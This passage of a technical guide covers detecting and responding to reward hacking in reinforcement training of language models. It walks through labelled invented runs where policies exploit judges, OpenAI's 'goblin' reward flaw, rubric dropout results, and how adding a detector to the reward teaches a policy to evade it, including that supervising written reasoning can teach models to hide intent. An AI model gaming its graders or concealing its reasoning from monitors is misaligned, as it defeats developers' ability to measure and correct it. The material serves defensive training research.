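| Every step | Each component of the reward, unscored outputs, output language, length relative to the source, repetition | The verdict on each criterion, unscored outputs, length, lists, praise, hedging |
| Every checkpoint, on the same 300 prompts | chrF against references, a held-out learned metric, anchor scores | A judge from another developer, with and without the rubric; questions with known answers; anchor scores |
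| Every fifth checkpoint, and after any warning sign | A bilingual reader checks 60 random translations against their sources | A reader compares 60 random replies with the starting model's replies to the same prompts |
| Halfway, at the end, and once after an alarm | Blind comparisons by bilingual raters | Blind comparisons by raters with the time and sources to check facts |

The log should also keep every prompt and output, along with the judge's version and instructions, because an investigation may need to rescore old outputs. Recording the verdict on each criterion requires no extra judge calls if a single call grades the whole rubric, as in *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026).

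Before training, developers should run every check on the starting policy to establish a baseline. They should also measure how often the judge gives undeserved credit separately from how often it wrongly withholds credit, since a policy can exploit only the first kind of error. When Mahmoud and colleagues screened candidate judges, Qwen3-30B-A3B wrongly credited 37.1% of medical criteria and wrongly rejected only 1.0%. GPT-OSS-20B wrongly credited 5.0%, close to the 4.8% for the much larger GPT-OSS-120B.

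### Two invented runs

Suppose a team trains a policy to translate English museum guides into Spanish, with COMETKiwi as the reward.

| Signal (invented) | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi (reward) | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| COMETKiwi on anchors | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| chrF | 55 | 57 | 56 | 51 |
| Wrong language | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Length relative to source | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.16 | 1.34 |

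The anchor scores haven't moved, so the judge hasn't changed. Freer wording could explain the drop in chrF, but it wouldn't normally make translations 20% longer than at step 100. The bilingual reader finds that many now end with a sentence of historical background that is not in the source. To test whether the judge rewards these additions, the team deletes them from a hundred translations and rescores both versions. If the shorter versions score lower, the team has found the exploit. Raters then compare translations from step 300 with those from step 100 to see how much harm it did.

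A second team trains a policy to answer health questions, with a commercial language model grading the answers against rubrics.

| Signal (invented) | Step 0 | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge (reward) | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Training judge on anchors | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Stronger judge, same rubric | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Win rate against starting model, no rubric | 50% | 57% | 52% | 41% |
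| Average length (words) | 220 | 300 | 410 | 560 |

The reward falls at step 200, but this is a false alarm about the policy. The anchor scores fell by more than the reward did, so the provider has probably changed the judge, and the stronger judge's score is still rising. The real problem appears at step 300. Both judges approve of the policy when they have the rubric, but without it the held-out judge prefers the starting model. This suggests that the rubric is at fault, not the grading. (The drop in win rate from 57% to 52% was too small to act on, because with 300 prompts each figure has a margin of error of almost 6 points.)

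| Pattern | Likely cause | What would confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and anchor scores shift together | The judge changed | Rescoring saved outputs |
| Reward rises, stronger judge with the same rubric stalls or falls, anchors stay flat | The policy exploits grading errors | Removing the suspect feature and rescoring |
| Both judges' scores rise with the rubric, but the win rate falls without it | The rubric leaves something out | Human comparisons without the rubric |
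| One component of the reward rises while another falls | One component dominates the training | Each component's correlation with the advantage |
| chrF falls and nothing else looks wrong | Freer wording | Bilingual raters |
| All scores rise, but readers find a new habit in many outputs | An exploit that works on every judge | Raters with time and sources |

### How many comparisons people must make

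Suppose raters choose between a current output and an earlier checkpoint's output for the same prompt. If the policy hasn't changed, the current version should win half the time. The number of comparisons needed to detect a fall from $p_0$ to $p_1$ is about

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2.$$

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, $z_\alpha$ is 1.96. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size, $z_\beta$ is 0.84. With $p_0 = 0.50$ and $p_1 = 0.45$, the required sample size is about 780.

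Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of producing at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% equally among the tests, so each has a level of 0.5% and $z_\alpha$ rises to 2.81.

| True win rate | One test | Each of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 780 | 1,330 |
| 40% | 194 | 330 |
| 35% | 85 | 145 |

A collapse as bad as the Llama readability run's, where the win rate fell to 35.6%, therefore takes few comparisons to confirm. Detecting the smaller fall at ten checkpoints takes about 13,300 comparisons, or more than 1,100 hours at five minutes each. The plan's three rounds would need about 1,040 comparisons each, or roughly 3,100 in total.

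These figures assume that every comparison uses a different prompt and has a winner. Five raters judging one prompt provide less information than one rater judging each of five prompts. If raters call a third of the comparisons ties, as they did for one language pair in the WALAR study, getting 780 decisions takes nearly 1,200 comparisons.

Comparing two checkpoints directly also helps. If each one is instead compared with the starting model on its own set of prompts, distinguishing win rates of 65% and 60% takes about 1,470 comparisons per checkpoint.

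### A stopping rule, and a separate final test

The team should write down its stopping rule before training starts. For example, it might stop if the held-out judge's score stays more than 2 points below its earlier best for three checkpoints in a row, though the right numbers depend on how noisy the scores are. Without a rule, the team can always cite the rising reward as a reason to train for another hundred steps. The rule needs exact thresholds because the estimated onset can depend heavily on them, as it did for one of the flaws planted by Wang and colleagues, who had specified their thresholds in advance.

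The score that selects a checkpoint will overstate that checkpoint's quality. Suppose 20 checkpoints are all exactly as good as the starting model, and a judge compares each with it on 300 prompts. The standard error of each win rate is 2.9 points, and the highest of 20 independent results is on average 1.87 standard errors too high. The selected checkpoint would therefore appear to win about 55% of the time. (With the same prompts at every checkpoint, the errors are partly shared and the effect is smaller.)

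Fresh prompts remove this error but not the judge's biases. If the judge overrates long answers, it will tend to pick a checkpoint that writes them, and then score that checkpoint too highly on any prompts. The final result should therefore come from a different evaluator, preferably people, on prompts that weren't used for the selection.

### What OpenAI reports about its own runs

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a flawed reward in models that reached the public. After GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that the model was oddly familiar. A safety researcher had noticed some strange creature metaphors and asked for the investigation to include them. The investigation found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175%. The increase didn't seem alarming at the time, but GPT-5.4 used creature words even more.

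The explanation was a personality setting called "Nerdy", which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared outputs from reinforcement training that mentioned goblins or gremlins with other outputs for the same task. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs that mentioned the creatures.

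Any team that logs its outputs and scores can make this comparison. It doesn't prove that the word itself raised the scores, because outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Rescoring the same outputs with the word edited out would test whether it did. The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, at nearly the same relative rate, so the fixed prompts at each checkpoint should include some that the reward was never meant to affect.

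OpenAI's newer safeguards, aimed mainly at dangerous actions by models, include a useful rule for handling alarms. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), teams are expected to pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely serious security violation is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the inference compute it covers. A drifting translation score is less urgent, but it would still help to pause training by default unless someone can explain the alarm by a set deadline.

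In September 2026, OpenAI also published guidelines for reinforcement training. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI recommends having both agents and people review training data, adjusting graders to penalise exploits, and storing transcripts where nobody can alter them.

OpenAI has since given outsiders a role in checking its training. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes OpenAI's agreement to give four organisations access to checkpoints and training data. One of them, Apollo Research, will publish a report on whether training rewarded models for working against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

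### What to do after an alarm

Stopping early has the most direct support. Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the rubric grader and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade separate test questions every 20 steps. In science, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score on those questions peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and fell to about 46% by step 600. But in the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, stopping at the right time would have preserved less than 2% of the panel's score.

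A peak becomes visible only after it has passed, so stopping early usually means returning to a saved checkpoint. If training then continues with the same reward, the policy will probably find the same exploit again. The earlier checkpoint may also be affected. Wolf and colleagues got better results by restarting from the original model in each round. OpenAI had started training GPT-5.5 before anyone found the cause of the goblins, and the model's fine-tuning data contained many of them. The company removed the faulty reward and filtered the data for future training, but it had to add an instruction to GPT-5.5's prompt to suppress the habit.

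Penalising a known exploit works well when the penalised feature is always wrong. The language penalty fixed the Llama translation run because a translation into the wrong language has no value. Penalties are riskier when good outputs also have the penalised feature. A penalty on copying made a question-answering policy decline to answer most questions, and a length penalty was followed by overconfidence.

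If the judge is the problem, a stronger one helps. When Mahmoud and colleagues had judges rate overall quality without rubrics, the ratings in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weaker training judge and by 0.95 with the stronger one. In science, they fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Retraining the judge on fresh labels is another option, but the policy may keep the behavior it learned before the retraining.

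There is less evidence for correcting the rubric, the obvious response to the dialogue run above. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest adding criteria for specific errors or changing the weights, but did not test either. Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing the Tail*, report that rubrics designed to distinguish between excellent answers substantially reduce overoptimisation. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training starts. Neither paper shows that a corrected rubric can fix a policy that has already learned to exploit the old one.

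### Rubric dropout

Yang and colleagues propose rubric dropout, which removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step, always keeping at least three. The judge scores all outputs for the same prompt on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A trick that satisfies one criterion earns nothing when that criterion is removed.

To see the effect, let $u$ be an output's lead over its group under the full rubric, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the method drops each criterion with probability $f$, the lead under the remaining criteria, $\tilde u$, has

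$$E[\tilde u] = (1-f)\,u, \qquad \text{Var}(\tilde u) = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2,$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$ and $\delta_k$ is the output's verdict on it (0 or 1) minus the group's average verdict. Suppose one output leads by 1 point because of a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of ten. With $f = 0.5$, both leads average 0.5. But the standard deviation is 0.5 for the output that relies on one criterion and only 0.16 for the other, so training gets a steadier signal from broad improvements. Yang and colleagues present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism. The same noise affects a good answer whose main advantage is one vital warning. Exempting such criteria from dropout is a variant they haven't tried.

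The table shows the results for the 8-billion-parameter policy. A criterion counts as wrongly credited if GPT-4o-mini accepts it and Claude rejects it.

| Test and dropout | Best held-out score | Average score, steps 400–600 | Wrongly credited criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, none | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.4% |
| Medicine, 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| Medicine, 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 37.2% |
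| Science, none | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| Science, 30% | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
| Science, 50% | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the policy trained with 50% dropout averaged 57.4% late in training, about 10 points below the best checkpoint from the run without dropout. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would have worked better than using dropout. Dropout is most useful when looking for the peak is impractical, or as extra protection after a restart. A length check would also have helped, since every late answer from the science policy trained without dropout hit the length limit.

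In medicine, removing 60% of the criteria gave a late average of 27.7%, slightly worse than no dropout. Giving more weight to criteria on which the outputs differed did worse still, at 27.0%, though Yang and colleagues tested a simplified version of that method.

The medical gains from dropout may be noise. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout twice. The late averages were 26.2% and 23.1%, compared with 23.2% without dropout, so only the first run showed a gain, of 3 points. The 7-point gain in science is more convincing because it is more than twice the difference between those two runs.

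Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria together. If three criteria repeat the same requirement, independent dropout at 50% removes all three only 12.5% of the time, whereas dropping them as a block does so 50% of the time. Block dropout scored between 0.8 and 2.8 points higher in six comparisons. However, the 2.8-point gain was measured against the weaker of two repeated runs, and block dropout would have scored slightly lower than the stronger one.

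### When a detector joins the reward

Responding to an alarm by adding the detector that raised it to the reward is risky, because the detector then becomes part of the proxy. The policy can raise its score either by dropping the bad behavior or by finding a version of it that the detector misses.

Suppose 500 of 1,000 outputs contain padding and a detector flags 400 of them. The team penalises flagged outputs and continues training. Later the detector flags only 10, but 200 outputs contain padding in a form it doesn't recognise. Padding has fallen by 60%, so the penalty did some good. But flags have fallen by 97.5%, and a developer who assumes the detector still catches 80% of cases would estimate that only about 12 padded outputs remain.

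The problem applies to any monitor. OpenAI warned in 2025 that strong supervision of a model's written reasoning can teach the model to hide its intent while continuing to misbehave. Its 2026 guidelines therefore recommend withholding that reasoning from automated graders.

Using a detector to choose between checkpoints also creates some selection pressure, but far less than including it in the reward. It affects one choice among perhaps 20 checkpoints, whereas in the reward it would affect training through about a million graded outputs. If a detector must be part of the reward, the team needs another check that works differently before training resumes. For padding, raters could mark unnecessary sentences in a random sample of outputs.
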